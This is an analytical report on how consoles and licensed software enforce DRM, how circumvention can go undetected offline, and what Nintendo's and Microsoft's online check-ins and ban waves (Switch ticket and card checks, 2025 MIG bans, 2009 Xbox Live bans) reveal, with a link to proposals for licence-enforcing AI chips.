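# Console ban waves and licence check-ins as evidence on detecting offline circumvention

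## How locked devices enforce rules, and why a broken lock can go unseen

A games console is a computer that its maker has locked to run only approved software. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo sell consoles, and publishers of ordinary computer programs put similar locks on the software they license to customers. These locks are called digital rights management (DRM), which means technical controls on how people can use software or media they have bought. Circumvention means defeating such a control so that the device or program does what the control forbids. A modified device is a console whose owner has changed its hardware or software for that purpose.

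Console makers sell their hardware for less than it costs to build and earn the difference back on games, as the firmware consultancy 3mdeb noted in *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), its write-up of a talk by a Microsoft engineer. Widespread copying therefore threatens the whole business, which explains much of the security design, and the person most likely to attempt it is the customer. Security on a PC mostly protects the owner from outsiders. Console makers worry less about theft of the user's data than about enforcing DRM and keeping hacked consoles off their online networks, according to the researchers Specter and ChendoChap, interviewed in Help Net Security's *Inside console security*. The owner has the device at home for years and can attack it with any tool he can afford. By 3mdeb's account, Microsoft's engineers accepted this and aimed to make modifying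 an Xbox One cost more than ten games, or about $600.

### Signed code and the chain of checks

The earliest consoles had no lock. The embedded-systems engineer Prado writes in *Breaking the console*, a history of the subject, that the Atari 2600 of 1977 would run any cartridge with the right connector. Nintendo's first home console in the American market (1985) had a small chip that exchanged a running sequence of bits with a matching chip in each licensed cartridge, and the console reset itself about once a second if the two fell out of step. Sony's PlayStation (1994) looked for a mark on the disc that consumer CD writers could not reproduce. Both designs tested the cartridge or disc rather than the game on it, so once it had passed, the processor would run whatever was on it.

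Signed code closes that gap. A digital signature depends on two mathematically linked numbers called keys. The maker uses a secret private key to compute a signature for each program it approves. Every console holds the public key, which can be used to check that a signature matches a program but not to create a new signature. If anyone alters the program, the signature no longer matches. According to slides in the archive of the cryptology association IACR (2002), the first Xbox's design treated the hardware as trusted, and the console verified the signature on every program before running it.

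But the verifying code is itself a program, and an owner could replace it with one that approves everything. Makers guard against this with a series of checks, usually called a chain of trust. When the power comes on, the first program to run is the boot ROM, a tiny program fixed permanently into a chip at the factory. It checks the next program and hands over control only if the check succeeds. That program checks the one after it, and so on through the firmware (the low-level software that runs a device or one of its components, such as a disc drive), the operating system and finally the game. On the first Xbox, in Prado's account, a hidden block of start-up code decrypted and verified a loader, the loader did the same for the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel checked the software. Nothing checks the boot ROM itself, so it has to be right when the chip leaves the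 factory.

The chain also depends on secrets, above all the keys that decrypt games and system software, which would not stay secret for long on an ordinary disk. Microsoft's security engineer Chen (2019) explained in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that the Xbox One treats all data from its flash storage, hard drive and even working memory as untrustworthy. It trusts only the main processor chip, because altering circuits that small is too expensive for a pirate. According to 3mdeb's notes on the talk, a dedicated security processor runs the start-up checks and stores a short fingerprint of each stage. Each key is available only at the stage that needs it.

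A program for ordinary PCs has fewer hardware protections to rely on, because its publisher did not design the machine. Lecture slides from the University of Arizona describe two older solutions. One is the dongle, a hardware token that comes with the program, which will not run without it. The other is to encrypt the program so that only one particular processor, which holds the matching key, can execute it.

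### A strong lock that failed: the original Xbox One

Chen said in 2019 that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, while the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had gone almost six years without such a break. The Xbox One kept that reputation until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a break of its boot ROM at RE//verse, a reverse-engineering conference in Florida. The console had gone on sale in November 2013, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* (2026), a little over twelve years earlier, which some headlines rounded up to thirteen.

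According to the abstract of his talk, which Thinkst reproduces in *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the lock lasted because Microsoft had protected and signed each layer of the system separately and tied the layers to a changing set of keys. Breaking one version therefore did not break the next. Researchers did get through some of the layers, and Prado mentions public work from 2024 that reached the kernel of one of the console's operating systems. Microsoft could replace those layers with an update, but not the boot ROM, which is part of the silicon and which every layer above it depends on. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* (2026) reports the result for the 2013 model only.

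Twelve years covers most of a console's commercial life, so the lock arguably met Microsoft's own standard. The same record is less reassuring for a rule that must hold for as long as anyone finds the hardware useful.

### Why a break makes no noise

None of the checks described so far sends a report to anyone. A console that rejects an unsigned program only displays an error on the owner's television. Circumvention either makes the forbidden program look approved or keeps the check from running. In both cases, the console's own software detects no violation.

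Nintendo's lock chip from 1985 is the simplest case. It could only respond to an unlicensed cartridge by resetting the console. Hobbyists found that disabling the chip stopped the resets and let the console start with any cartridge, because no other component checked cartridges.

In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had made a mistake in producing its signatures for PlayStation 3 software, and that the mistake exposed the private key. Another researcher, George Hotz, then published the key, which let anyone sign a program as if they were Sony. When a PlayStation 3 checked such a program, it worked correctly and found a valid signature, so it had no fault to record.

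A device can include a component that reports violations, but if that component is ordinary software on the same machine, whoever controls the machine also controls the reports. Specter and ChendoChap explain that most of the PlayStation 4's security model sat in the kernel, which also handled all communication with the separate security processor. An attacker who had taken over the kernel could alter that communication. Salowey and Hanna (2012) make the general point in *The Network Endpoint Assessment (NEA) Asokan Attack Analysis*, a document of the internet standards body IETF: "It's easy for an endpoint to simply lie about its posture." An endpoint is any device on a network, and its posture is its security state.

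Their defence is a separate measuring agent, which can be hardware, software or firmware but must be especially hard to compromise. The agent observes which software the device has loaded and reports this to the server, while the rest of the device only relays the messages. Windows PCs have had something similar since 2012. Malicious software that starts early enough can hide from antivirus programs, so Microsoft's *Measured Boot* measures each start-up component and keeps the record in a separate security chip.

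A device may still report a broken lock, unless the break reaches the component that would have reported it or bypasses that component. Both are realistic. The published PlayStation 4 attacks that Prado describes took hold after the console had started normally, so a start-up record on a machine like that would list only genuine components. The boot ROM runs first, so an attacker who breaks it can in principle control what later components record. Microsoft's *Force firmware code to be measured and attested by Secure Launch* (2020) acknowledges this dependence for PCs, warning that Windows' protections work properly only if the firmware and hardware beneath them are trustworthy.

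### Breaking a lock, learning of a method, finding a device

News stories about a "hacked console" tend to treat three events as one, though they can happen years apart: someone breaks the lock, perhaps on a single machine; the maker learns that a working method exists; and the maker identifies a particular console as modified.

The Nintendo Switch 2 is a current example. Haddick (2026), in *Hackers Begin Dumping Nintendo Switch 2 Games*, reports that hackers first gained limited access through an app that is no longer on sale. By late October 2026, with help from large language models, they had extended that access far enough to copy the console's firmware and complete games. They discussed the work on public forums, where Nintendo can read about it, and Haddick expects a prompt patch. But Nintendo can't tell from this which consoles people have modified. The modification also lapses when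 the console shuts down, and the owner has to repeat it. A console that has just restarted may therefore be running only Nintendo's own software, and any evidence would have to come from what the console did or stored while it was modified.

Makers often learn of a circumvention method from the person who found it. Someone reported a chain of five PlayStation 5 flaws to Sony through HackerOne, a service that passes vulnerability reports to companies. In 2018 Kate Temkin and the ReSwitched team disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of the original Switch. Nintendo then knew that every console with the first version of the chip was vulnerable, and that no update could fix the flaw, only a revised chip. This detailed knowledge of the method still did not let Nintendo distinguish the owners who had used the flaw from the millions who had not.

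Modified consoles are probably a small share of the total. Barr (2026), in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles*, writes that PlayStation 5 owners are now using a jailbreak to pirate games, but he thinks the vast majority of players will never have the time or patience to modify a console. He gives no figures. If he is right, a maker acting against individual devices has to find a minority among a very large number of honest customers, and even a low error rate could affect many of them.

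Once a maker knows how a circumvention method works, it can write a patch or redesign a chip, though a patch only protects consoles that install it. To issue a console ban, the maker has to identify a particular device, which it then refuses to serve online whichever account uses it. Makers sometimes issue these bans in large batches, known as ban waves. A maker could identify a modified console before it understands the method if the console sends a server something that no genuine machine would send.

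### Local enforcement and check-ins

When a console verifies a signature or rejects a disc, it is doing local enforcement, which means the device applies the rule itself and reports to no one. This works without a network connection, but if it fails while the console is offline, only the owner finds out.

A check-in is any contact between a device or program and a server that can assess whether it is genuine or licensed. Signing in to play online can be a check-in, and so can renewing a software licence. Unlike the console, the server is out of the owner's physical reach. He may control every byte the console sends, but he does not control the records the server compares those bytes with or the decision it makes.

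Many check-ins rely on attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* provides the standard terms. A device, called the attester, produces evidence about itself. A verifier checks the evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. For a console, the maker's servers would normally act as both verifier and relying party, and the evidence would carry a signature tied to a device certificate, a credential unique to that machine. The maker can then withhold online services from a device it doesn't trust. Microsoft's *Control the health of Windows devices* recommends that companies release sensitive content only to devices that have passed such an assessment. Console makers do much the same with online play. Prado notes that an owner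 who jailbreaks a PlayStation 4 loses access to the PlayStation Network.

A server has to infer a device's state from the messages it receives. Most of Salowey and Hanna's document concerns an attack in which a compromised machine passes on a clean machine's report as its own. The report is accurate and properly signed, but it describes a different machine. Their countermeasure is to bind the report cryptographically to the connection that carries it. They also ask for protection against deleted messages and sessions cut short, since an incomplete report can mislead too. None of these measures helps if the device never connects. The maker's server cannot distinguish a modified console that stays offline from an unmodified one that nobody is using.

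This matters to AI governance researchers because some of them want AI chips to enforce rules in much the same way. The fullest early proposal is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Under it, a security module on each data-centre chip would stop the chip from working unless it held a valid operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. CNAS stresses that this requires no secret monitoring of users; where a rule calls for proof, the user could prove specific claims about a computation without revealing sensitive data. Related ideas include offline licensing, in which new licences need not arrive over a network, and location verification, which checks roughly where a chip is. A scheme that reports less is easier for chip owners and foreign governments to accept, but it also leaves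 the regulator less able to detect circumvention, like a console maker whose customer has disconnected the console from the network. CNAS concedes that commercial versions of the technology are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It asks for much stronger protection and, as an intermediate step, for chips on which tampering leaves indelible marks, though someone would still have to visit the data centre to look for them.

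## What Nintendo's servers can tell when a Switch reconnects

The most detailed public description of a console check-in comes from a well-known console hacker who uses the name SciresM. In June 2018 he explained on Reddit how a Nintendo Switch gets permission to play a game online. The Switch's boot ROM flaw was public by then, and CGMagazine reported that a group called Team-Xecuter released a product on 18 June that let Switch owners play copied game cards. SciresM admired the design of Nintendo's system and warned that the company would ban the consoles of people who pirated games.

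SciresM studied the console's side of the exchange. *Application Authorization (Switch/3DS)*, by the wiki user ScotttheAnimator1979, gives the fullest retelling of his post and identifies where the Switch's software assembles two of its requests. Anyone who can read that software can see what the console sends. It is harder to establish what Nintendo's servers do with the data, because outsiders see only the tokens and error messages that come back. Nintendo has not published its method, so any account of what a server compares is an outsider's inference, though some of these inferences are strong.

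### Four steps to an online game

The console first tests its connection by contacting a Nintendo test server and checking the reply for a particular line. This exchange contains no information about the game or the player's account. A failed test shows only that the console can't reach Nintendo, as would happen if a hotel's log-in page replied without that line.

The second step is device authorisation. Every Switch has its own device certificate, and the server refuses any connection without a valid one, according to Pretendo Network, a volunteer project that builds substitutes for Nintendo's discontinued online services and documents the current ones. The server then sends a random value, called a challenge, which expires after a minute. The console uses a secret key to compute a short code from the challenge, its system software version and the name of the system function requesting the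 connection. The server can do the same calculation and compare the results. A wrong code shows that the sender lacks the key. Replaying an earlier correct reply doesn't work because the challenge has changed.

If the code is right and Nintendo has not banned that certificate, the server returns a 24-hour token that many other Nintendo servers require. If Nintendo has banned the certificate, the server returns an error.

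A modified console should be able to pass this step, because it is a real Switch with a real certificate and the real key, and the published request includes nothing about its software except the system version. The step is weak as attestation, since Nintendo learns which console is connecting but very little about its state.

Account authorisation comes third. The console logs in to a Nintendo Account much as a web browser logs in to a website, and the server checks the credentials and whether Nintendo has blocked the account. Nintendo can infer little about the console from a failure. But the console sends its device certificate with the request, so Nintendo can link a blocked account to the console it was using, and presumably to any other account that signs in there.

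The last step is authorisation for the specific game. The console sends its device token, the game's identifier and version number, and some evidence that the player has a right to the game. In return it gets a second token, also valid for 24 hours, which the game's own servers require. Nintendo gets most of its known information about piracy from this evidence, which differs between downloaded games and game cards.

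### Why the ban stays with the console

Each Switch has a unique certificate, so Nintendo can refuse a particular console at the second step, before anyone logs in. The owner can't get around this with a new account. A maker that couldn't tell its consoles apart could still block an account or an internet address, but the owner could change either.

SciresM described this as a change from the 3DS, Nintendo's previous handheld. TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Switch Piracy is “Unstoppable”* quotes him as writing that on the Switch, "Nintendo can tell what console makes a given request." According to Ars Technica's *Inside Nintendo’s “perfect” method for detecting online Switch piracy*, owners of a banned 3DS could get back online with a fake token until Nintendo banned that token too.

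Nintendo technically bans a console's certificate. TorrentFreak and Ars Technica both report that the certificate is stored in the TrustZone, a protected part of the processor, while Pretendo Network says it is in a store of factory data and that an owner can copy it out. If Pretendo Network is right, the certificate is less closely tied to the hardware than the 2018 reports implied. But only Nintendo can sign a new certificate, so any replacement has to come from another genuine console.

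The 3DS also had a weakness in its game cards. Each card carried a header, a block of identifying data, and people could reuse a legitimate card's header with other games. Nintendo could therefore learn little from a valid header about what the player was running.

Nintendo seems to have quickly brought part of the Switch's method to the older 3DS. ScotttheAnimator1979 dates the change to a firmware update of 30 July 2018, after which a 3DS sent proof of purchase when it downloaded a game from Nintendo's servers. The update was apparently aimed at an app that let people download games from those servers without paying. Owners of modified 3DS consoles could already turn off the signature check on their own machines, but they couldn't turn off the same check on Nintendo's server.

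### Downloaded games and the signed ticket

A game bought from Nintendo's online shop comes with a ticket, a small file that names the game, the console it is for and the account that bought it. Nintendo signs each ticket, as it signs software.

Suppose Ana buys a game and Ben copies it from her, along with its ticket. When Ben takes the game online, his console presents its own device certificate and a ticket that identifies Ana's console and account. The ticket's signature is valid, but the console and account don't match Ben's. Ben could edit the ticket to identify his own console and account, but that would invalidate the signature. *Nintendo’s Method for Detecting Online Switch Piracy* quotes SciresM as saying that people who pirate games "definitionally cannot have well-signed tickets for their consoles."

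If Ben has no ticket at all, the console sends a special request labelled as having no certificate. Both ScotttheAnimator1979 and Pretendo Network report that this request leads to a ban. Pretendo Network says it can only occur on a retail console when someone has installed the game by unofficial means, "which is usually a piracy attempt". Most broken locks send no signal, but here the modified console's own software sends the incriminating message. An owner with enough control of the machine could presumably block that message, but he would still have no valid ticket to send in its place.

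From system version 15.0.0, which was in use by October 2022, the Switch no longer sends the ticket. It contacts a separate licence server, identifies the licence and the account, and receives a token to send instead, as Pretendo Network documents. The decision now appears to rest on Nintendo's own sales records. That would make the check more robust, because if Nintendo's signing key leaked, as Sony's did for the PlayStation 3, a pirate could forge a ticket but could not add a purchase to Nintendo's database.

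### How far "perfect" goes

SciresM wrote that Nintendo can "perfectly detect" whether someone has legitimately bought a digital copy, and that this "perfectly prevents online piracy" of downloads. GamesIndustry.biz's headline, *New security measure from Nintendo 'perfectly prevents' digital piracy on the Switch*, left out the word "online", which is the main condition. A server can only check a ticket or licence when a game requests permission to go online, and someone who plays a pirated game offline never triggers that request.

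The condition also matters when a console reconnects after a long time offline. In the published sequence, the fourth step concerns only the game going online at that moment. A Switch that ran pirated games offline for six months and then reconnected to play a legitimate one would pass all four steps as SciresM described them. Nintendo might still detect the piracy another way. Pretendo Network lists more than a dozen system functions that request device tokens, including parental controls, and SciresM's sequence does not cover everything they send.

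Even online, "perfectly" describes a comparison that Nintendo can make. SciresM could see that the console sent everything the comparison required, but not whether the servers checked every field on every request. The bans that people reported suggest that the servers check a good deal. An unforgeable ticket also doesn't protect owners from faults elsewhere in the system. According to GamesRadar+'s *Sudden wave of Switch 2 online bans*, a server problem at Nintendo left some honest Switch 2 owners with the message that announces a permanent ban.

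The claim is therefore close to right about what Nintendo can detect for online downloads. For game cards, SciresM said only that certificate sharing "should be fairly detectable".

### Game cards and the certificate that turns up twice

Each game card carries a unique certificate rather than a buyer's name, because people lend, give away and sell cards. Nintendo signs the certificate when it writes the card at the factory. The certificate contains encrypted information about the card, including which game is on it, and other data that outsiders have not identified.

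The server can check the signature and confirm that the certificate belongs to the game in question, which closes the 3DS loophole. Neither check exposes a complete copy of a card, because the copy includes the genuine certificate. The copy may be exposed if the same certificate appears on other people's consoles. Nintendo can also compare the certificate with its reward-point records, because players could redeem points from a card, which linked its certificate to their account.

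SciresM reported on 20 June 2018 that Nintendo had begun to ban card certificates, and he identified the resulting error message. Nintendo Insider treated his report as confirmation. CGMagazine cited reports that in some cases Nintendo had banned the copied card but not the console, and noted that the company had not commented. Pretendo Network's list of server errors includes one for a banned card, which is consistent with these reports. Banning a copied card also disables online play for whoever holds the original.

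Take an invented example, in which the server receives one card certificate from three consoles in a single day.

| Time | Console and apparent place | Honest explanations still open |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A, Leeds | The owner is playing |
| 14:00 | B, Leeds | The owner sold or lent the card at lunchtime |
| 15:00 | A, Leeds | B's owner handed the card back, as siblings might |
| 15:10 | C, Madrid | Hardly any, since no card travels that far in ten minutes |

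At 14:00 the record shows one certificate on two consoles, although nothing improper has happened. A rule that banned any certificate seen on two consoles in a day would punish people for ordinary resale. The 15:00 entry could still come from one household sharing a card. Only the fourth entry makes a copy very likely, and a cautious investigator would first rule out the possibility that C's owner lives in Leeds and uses a service that disguises his location.

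Press accounts describe a narrower trigger. Tom's Hardware's *After just 12 days, Nintendo is already nuking Switch 2 console accounts* reports that Nintendo can flag piracy when two users play the same game online at the same time from a single copy, and Engadget's *Switch 2 user warns about accidental ban after playing preowned game cards* gives much the same rule. Neither article cites Nintendo as its source for this. Under this rule, the lunchtime sale would not be flagged, but neither would two friends who take turns playing a shared copy.

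It is also harder to apply than it sounds. Console A received a 24-hour token at 10:00, so its permission lasts until 10:00 the next day, even if the card is gone. If the server counted overlapping tokens, it would still flag the sale. To avoid that, Nintendo would need to know when each player was online, or whether the card was still in the slot.

Nintendo has worked on the second of these. According to Pretendo Network, a console has had to answer a cryptographic challenge since system version 9.0.0 to show that the card is physically present, and Nintendo redesigned the challenge in version 19.0.0. The project has not worked out how the card produces its answer; its documentation on the calculation reads, "I have no idea how this works."

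The certificate can show that a copy exists, but not who has it. A's owner may have copied the card before selling it. B's owner would then have paid for a genuine card with the same certificate as A's copy. Engadget reports that Nintendo has lifted at least one Switch 2 ban after a buyer of used cards showed proof of purchase.

### The MIG bans of June 2025

The MIG Flash, formerly called the MIG Switch, is a reprogrammable cartridge that imitates a Switch game card. It holds copies of many games on a memory card, and the user changes games by pressing a button. Those copies may come from a pirate site or from cards the user owns.

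*Nintendo is banning Switch 2 users for piracy* (Android Authority, 2025) reports that people who loaded only their own games on the original Switch generally escaped a ban. This would be expected if Nintendo was looking for duplicates, because a certificate that appears on only one console looks like a card in normal use. It also suggests that the imitation card was good enough to pass whatever checks the older console and Nintendo's servers made.

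The Switch 2 went on sale in early June 2025. Tom's Guide reports that around 12 June the MIG team announced that its cartridge worked on the new console, then later deleted the post. Within days, owners were posting pictures of an error message. One of them, SwitchTools, wrote on X on 16 June that Nintendo had banned a test console after it ran "perfectly legal dumps of my own cartridges". Several people on Reddit reported similar bans. According to these reports, only the individual consoles lost online services, and the owners' accounts were not banned.

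Nintendo's support page *Error Codes* confirms that the message, code 2124-4508, means the console has been permanently banned for a breach of the user agreements. Its examples of breaches are as broad as unauthorised transactions, and it does not explain how Nintendo detects them. Fortune (2025) reported that in May Nintendo had added to its user agreement the right to make a console "permanently unusable in whole or in part", a harsher penalty than any described in the June reports.

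If the owners told the truth, duplicate certificates are a poor explanation for the bans, because nobody else should have been using their cards. The exceptions would be if a previous owner had copied a card or the original was running in another console at the same time. SwitchTools concluded only that Nintendo "can detect something". Android Authority reported that inserting the cartridge and trying to load a game could lead to a ban even if the game failed to start. Tom's Hardware thought changes in the MIG's latest firmware were more likely to have caused the bans than pirated games.

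On the older console, Nintendo apparently had to notice the same certificate in two places. These accounts suggest that on the Switch 2 it may be able to recognise that the object in the slot is not a Nintendo card. Nintendo could then catch a user who plays alone and never shares a copy, but it could not tell from this whether the user had paid for the games.

The detection mechanism is unknown. An imitation card might fail the redesigned card challenge or answer it in a recognisable way, but no published evidence connects the challenge to the bans. The console might equally record a card's odd behaviour and send the record later. The user reports are consistent with both explanations.

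Those reports are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. SwitchTools supported the claim with a photograph of a stack of games and a handwritten note, which is decent proof of owning the cards but doesn't show what was on the cartridge. Anyone who had loaded pirated games had an obvious reason to deny it. People who used a MIG online and kept their access had little reason to post, and Nintendo has released no figures, so nobody outside the company can estimate what share of these cartridges it detected.

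Whether these were false bans depends on the rule in question. An owner who copied only his own cards may not have pirated anything, but the agreement prohibits getting round Nintendo's protections "through the use of any hardware or software". That wording plausibly covers a cartridge that imitates a game card, whatever it contains.

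## The Xbox 360 disc checks and why bans came in waves

The MIG cartridge lets a Switch play copied games by imitating a genuine game card. Xbox 360 owners did much the same with discs almost twenty years earlier, and Microsoft's response included what is probably the best-known console ban wave.

### How the console checked a disc

The Xbox 360 went on sale in November 2005 and took its games on DVDs, which were easy to copy on a PC. Its main processor ran only programs that Microsoft had signed. But an exact copy of a game included Microsoft's signature, so it passed the signature check too.

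Microsoft relied on the disc drive to detect copies. Genuine discs had deliberate faults in particular places and a list of tests for the drive to run. The drive checked for the faults, which an ordinary DVD burner doesn't reproduce, and reported the result. The rest of the console had no other way to examine the disc, so the game could start if the drive reported that the disc was genuine.

The drive was a small computer with its own firmware, most of which Microsoft had not written. Several manufacturers supplied the drives, and they usually adapted the firmware from a product they already sold. In May 2006, six months after the launch, a hobbyist released altered firmware for one make of drive. With it installed, the drive read a copied disc but gave the results that a genuine disc would have produced. The console's processor still checked signatures correctly and accepted the drive's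 report, as Microsoft had designed it to.

Microsoft had anticipated part of this. Each drive held a secret key that matched one console, which would not start games from a drive with the wrong key. But the key only identified the drive, so an owner who altered the original drive's firmware still had the right key. The Switch's device certificate has the same limitation.

An owner with altered drive firmware could play pirated games but could not run his own programs, because the processor still required signed code.

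### What Microsoft could check online

Xbox 360 consoles checked in with Microsoft through Xbox Live, its online service. Only consoles with the latest system software could connect, so anyone who wanted to play online had to install whatever new checks Microsoft had written. In November 2009, EFF, an American digital-rights group, quoted terms of use that let Microsoft send data or applications to a console "for the express purpose of detecting an unauthorized modification".

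Bans for altered drives had begun by 2007. *Microsoft Starts Banning Modded Xbox 360s on LIVE*, a post on the hardware site TechPowerUp by a contributor called malware, reported that Microsoft seemed to have found a way to recognise altered firmware on two makes of drive, Hitachi-LG and Toshiba-Samsung. Owners who tried to connect got an error code. The bans applied to consoles, so owners kept their accounts.

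Some of the banned owners had installed newer firmware with "disc-jitter" added. The post doesn't explain the term, but it presumably meant small irregularities like those a drive shows when it reads a real pressed disc. If so, the firmware's developers had guessed that Microsoft was looking for responses that were too regular, and had tried to make them less so. Since Microsoft banned these consoles anyway, either the imitation wasn't good enough or Microsoft was looking at something else.

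The contest went on for years. Microsoft's updates overwrote altered drive firmware with official versions, and the drive manufacturers made later models harder to alter. In 2011 Microsoft introduced a new disc format with revised tests. Hobbyists kept producing firmware to pass the new checks, although some late drives needed physical work on the chip before an owner could install the altered firmware.

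Microsoft had the easier task in one respect, because it needed only one reliable difference between a drive with altered firmware and a genuine one. The firmware's developers had to make it match a genuine drive in every way that Microsoft might examine, including ways they had not thought of. They could study a genuine drive and the console's software for as long as they liked, but they could not see Microsoft's records. Firmware that passed every known check might fail one that Microsoft added later.

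### The bans of November 2009

Microsoft had warned owners on 13 November 2008 that modifying a console to play copied games would void the warranty and permanently end their access to Xbox Live, according to The Register's *Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live* (2009). It was already enforcing the rule. Kotaku's *Microsoft Swings Xbox Live Banhammer, Thousands Fall* described forums full of people who had lost access that month, many of them discussing pirated copies of two new games, *Gears of War 2* and *Call of Duty: World at War*. Game Developer (2008) reported that Larry Hryb, the service's programming director, wrote that Microsoft had acted against "a small percentage of Xbox 360 consoles". Xbox Live had more than 14 million members at the time.

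More bans followed around the release of *Halo 3: ODST* in autumn 2009. Kotaku reported that Hryb repeated the warning early that November and said Microsoft was "actively banning consoles" modified to play pirated games.

*Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* came out on 10 November and set a record for online play on Xbox Live. Marc Whitten, who ran the service, told GamesBeat that two million people had been logged in at the same time (*Microsoft’s Xbox Live chief on banning modders and browsing Facebook photos*). Around the launch, many owners found that Microsoft had banned their consoles, though the machines still worked offline.

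Kotaku placed the bans before the game's release, and NBC Bay Area shortly after it. Both may be right, because the bans seem to have run over several days. The first figure for the number of bans appeared in a blog post on 9 November, and on 13 November HITBSecNews (2009) relayed a report of a second round.

Microsoft told The Register on 11 November that it had removed "a small percentage" of Xbox Live's "more than 20m members". It refused to give a number. The Register could not establish whether Microsoft had cut these people off in the previous few days or over Xbox Live's seven years.

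The press published its own figures. MCV, a British games trade publication, and Game Informer both gave a range of 600,000 to one million. MCV also noted that the story had made the front page of the newspaper *Metro*. According to Kotaku, the one-million figure came from the business technology magazine *InformationWeek*.

### Where the figures came from

The 600,000 figure seems to come from one anonymous person. In *Have 600,000 modders lost Xbox Live access in Microsoft cull?*, happygeek, a writer on the technology forum DaniWeb, attributed it at the time to an online post that cited a "trusty source" in a call centre handling Xbox accounts. A reader later copied what appears to be the same post into the comments under Chalk (2009), *Microsoft Denies Banning a Million Users*. In that version, the blogger's friend at the call centre said that Microsoft had disabled 600,000 accounts in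 the United States and Canada so far, and that staff had instructions to push for a million by the end of the holidays.

The figure of one million started out as a target to be reached several weeks later, but within days the press was reporting it as a total. The reader believed that *InformationWeek* had taken its figure from this post, which is plausible but unproven. Someone answering calls would know that the phones were busy, but might not know the total for two countries.

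| Date in November 2009 | Where the figure appeared | Figure | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Blog post, copied under Chalk's article | 600,000 so far, with a million as the target | An anonymous call-centre worker |
| 11 | The Register | About 600,000, or 3% of members | Figures circulating online |
| 12 | Game Informer | 600,000 to one million | None |
| 13 | HITBSecNews | About one million, or 5% of consoles | Reports of a second round |
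| 19 | Whitten, in GamesBeat | Not a million | Microsoft's own knowledge, with no number released |

"It wasn't a million people," Whitten told GamesBeat, adding that the claim came from a single news source. His denial was firm, but it would be literally true of 900,000 people or 9,000. The phrase "a small percentage" doesn't narrow the range much either, because a company might describe one per cent of 20 million (200,000) or three per cent (600,000) as small.

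The reports also mixed up consoles, accounts and people. Microsoft banned consoles, and in 2008 it gave the share in terms of consoles. A year later, The Register reported a share of members. Four members of one family might share a banned console, and one player might own two consoles. None of the press reports tried to convert between the two measures.

Some journalists doubted the range from the start. GamesBeat's *Microsoft boots lots of Xbox 360 “modders” from Xbox Live* said it "sounds pretty high" and noted that earlier bans on the first Xbox had removed perhaps 1 per cent of that console's online community. EFF, though, inferred from the number of banned consoles on resale sites that the total was still large. The true number could reasonably be anywhere from the low tens of thousands to several hundred thousand, so it is a poor starting point for estimating how many modified consoles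 Microsoft missed.

Microsoft never explained how it identified the consoles. *Microsoft Bans Thousands of Pirated Xbox 360s from Xbox Live* (Infopackets) quotes a spokesperson as saying that all the banned consoles "have been verified to have violated the terms of use", but that Microsoft does not reveal specifics. Altered disc drives are the most likely target, because Microsoft's statements refer to consoles modified to play pirated discs, and happygeek found European owners reporting bans for altered drive firmware. Game Informer claimed that using hard drives from other manufacturers would also lead to a ban, but Microsoft's published statements don't mention this.

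Playing a game before its release is another possible signal. NBC Bay Area reported that a copy of *Modern Warfare 2* was on file-sharing sites before the release date, and only a modified console could run it. A console that went online with the game before its release would have stood out, although a shop might have sold the disc early. Microsoft told GamesBeat that nobody who had bought a retail copy and played it on an unmodified console would face action. This suggests Microsoft did not treat the date of play as sufficient proof, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft considered the date at all.

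### Why a maker might collect evidence and ban later

Companies that fight cheating in PC games have been more open about why they delay bans. Valve, which owns the Steam game store, runs Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC), which detects programs that give players an unfair advantage, such as automatic aiming. Valve's *Goals and methodology*, written for game developers, describes how VAC marks a cheater's account for "a delayed ban", which takes effect a few days after the detection. One stated aim is to make it hard for cheaters to find out whether VAC can detect a given program. Valve's bans still come in waves, and PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026) covered a disputed one in January 2026.

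Riot Games, which makes the shooting game *Valorant*, writes in *Vanguard x VALORANT* that it can often detect a cheater at once but holds back the ban. If it banned immediately, a cheat developer could change one thing, open a new account and see whether that account was banned. After enough attempts, the developer would know what Riot had detected and could design around it.

The same logic applies to consoles. Suppose a hobbyist has written new altered firmware and wants to know whether the console's maker can detect it. He installs it on a spare console and goes online. If bans are immediate, he loses that console within a day, but he learns that this version is unsafe before anyone else has installed it. If eight features of the firmware could have revealed it, he can find the one that did in three more tests by changing half of the remaining candidates each time. He would lose at most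 three more consoles and three days.

Now suppose the maker records the detection and waits six months. The test console keeps working, so the hobbyist concludes the firmware is safe and releases it. If 1,000 people a week install it and go online, the maker has evidence against about 26,000 consoles by the time it acts. A richer hobbyist could buy eight more consoles and run all his tests at once, but he would still wait six months for the result.

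The 26,000 figure is a best case for the maker because it requires the detection method to work from the first week and every user to connect. If half of them stay offline, the figure falls to 13,000. Cautious owners may also hold off when they know that the maker bans in waves, since six months without bans is then only weak evidence of safety.

A wave also gives away information, but later. Once thousands of owners lose access on the same day, they can compare notes about which drives and firmware versions escaped. The TechPowerUp post shows how quickly this happens, because it already named the two makes of drive and reported that the firmware with added jitter had failed. The maker should therefore expect a detection method to lose much of its value after a big wave. It can slow modders down by banning consoles with different modifications on the same day, so that the date reveals little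 about the cause. In *Vanguard x LoL*, an article about *League of Legends*, Riot Games refers to "seemingly arbitrary bans" as a way of hiding its methods.

Delaying bans only works if the maker also keeps quiet about what it found. Valve does not tell banned players which program led to the ban because the information would benefit only cheat developers, according to *Valve Anti-Cheat* on the volunteer-edited wiki Valve Developer Community. Gabe Newell, Valve's head, made a rare exception by describing one detection method, as PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell* reported. Some paid cheats had a licence check that contacted the seller's server to confirm that the user had paid, and Valve looked for traces of that contact on the player's computer. The method depended on secrecy, since a cheat developer who knew about it could presumably have removed the traces.

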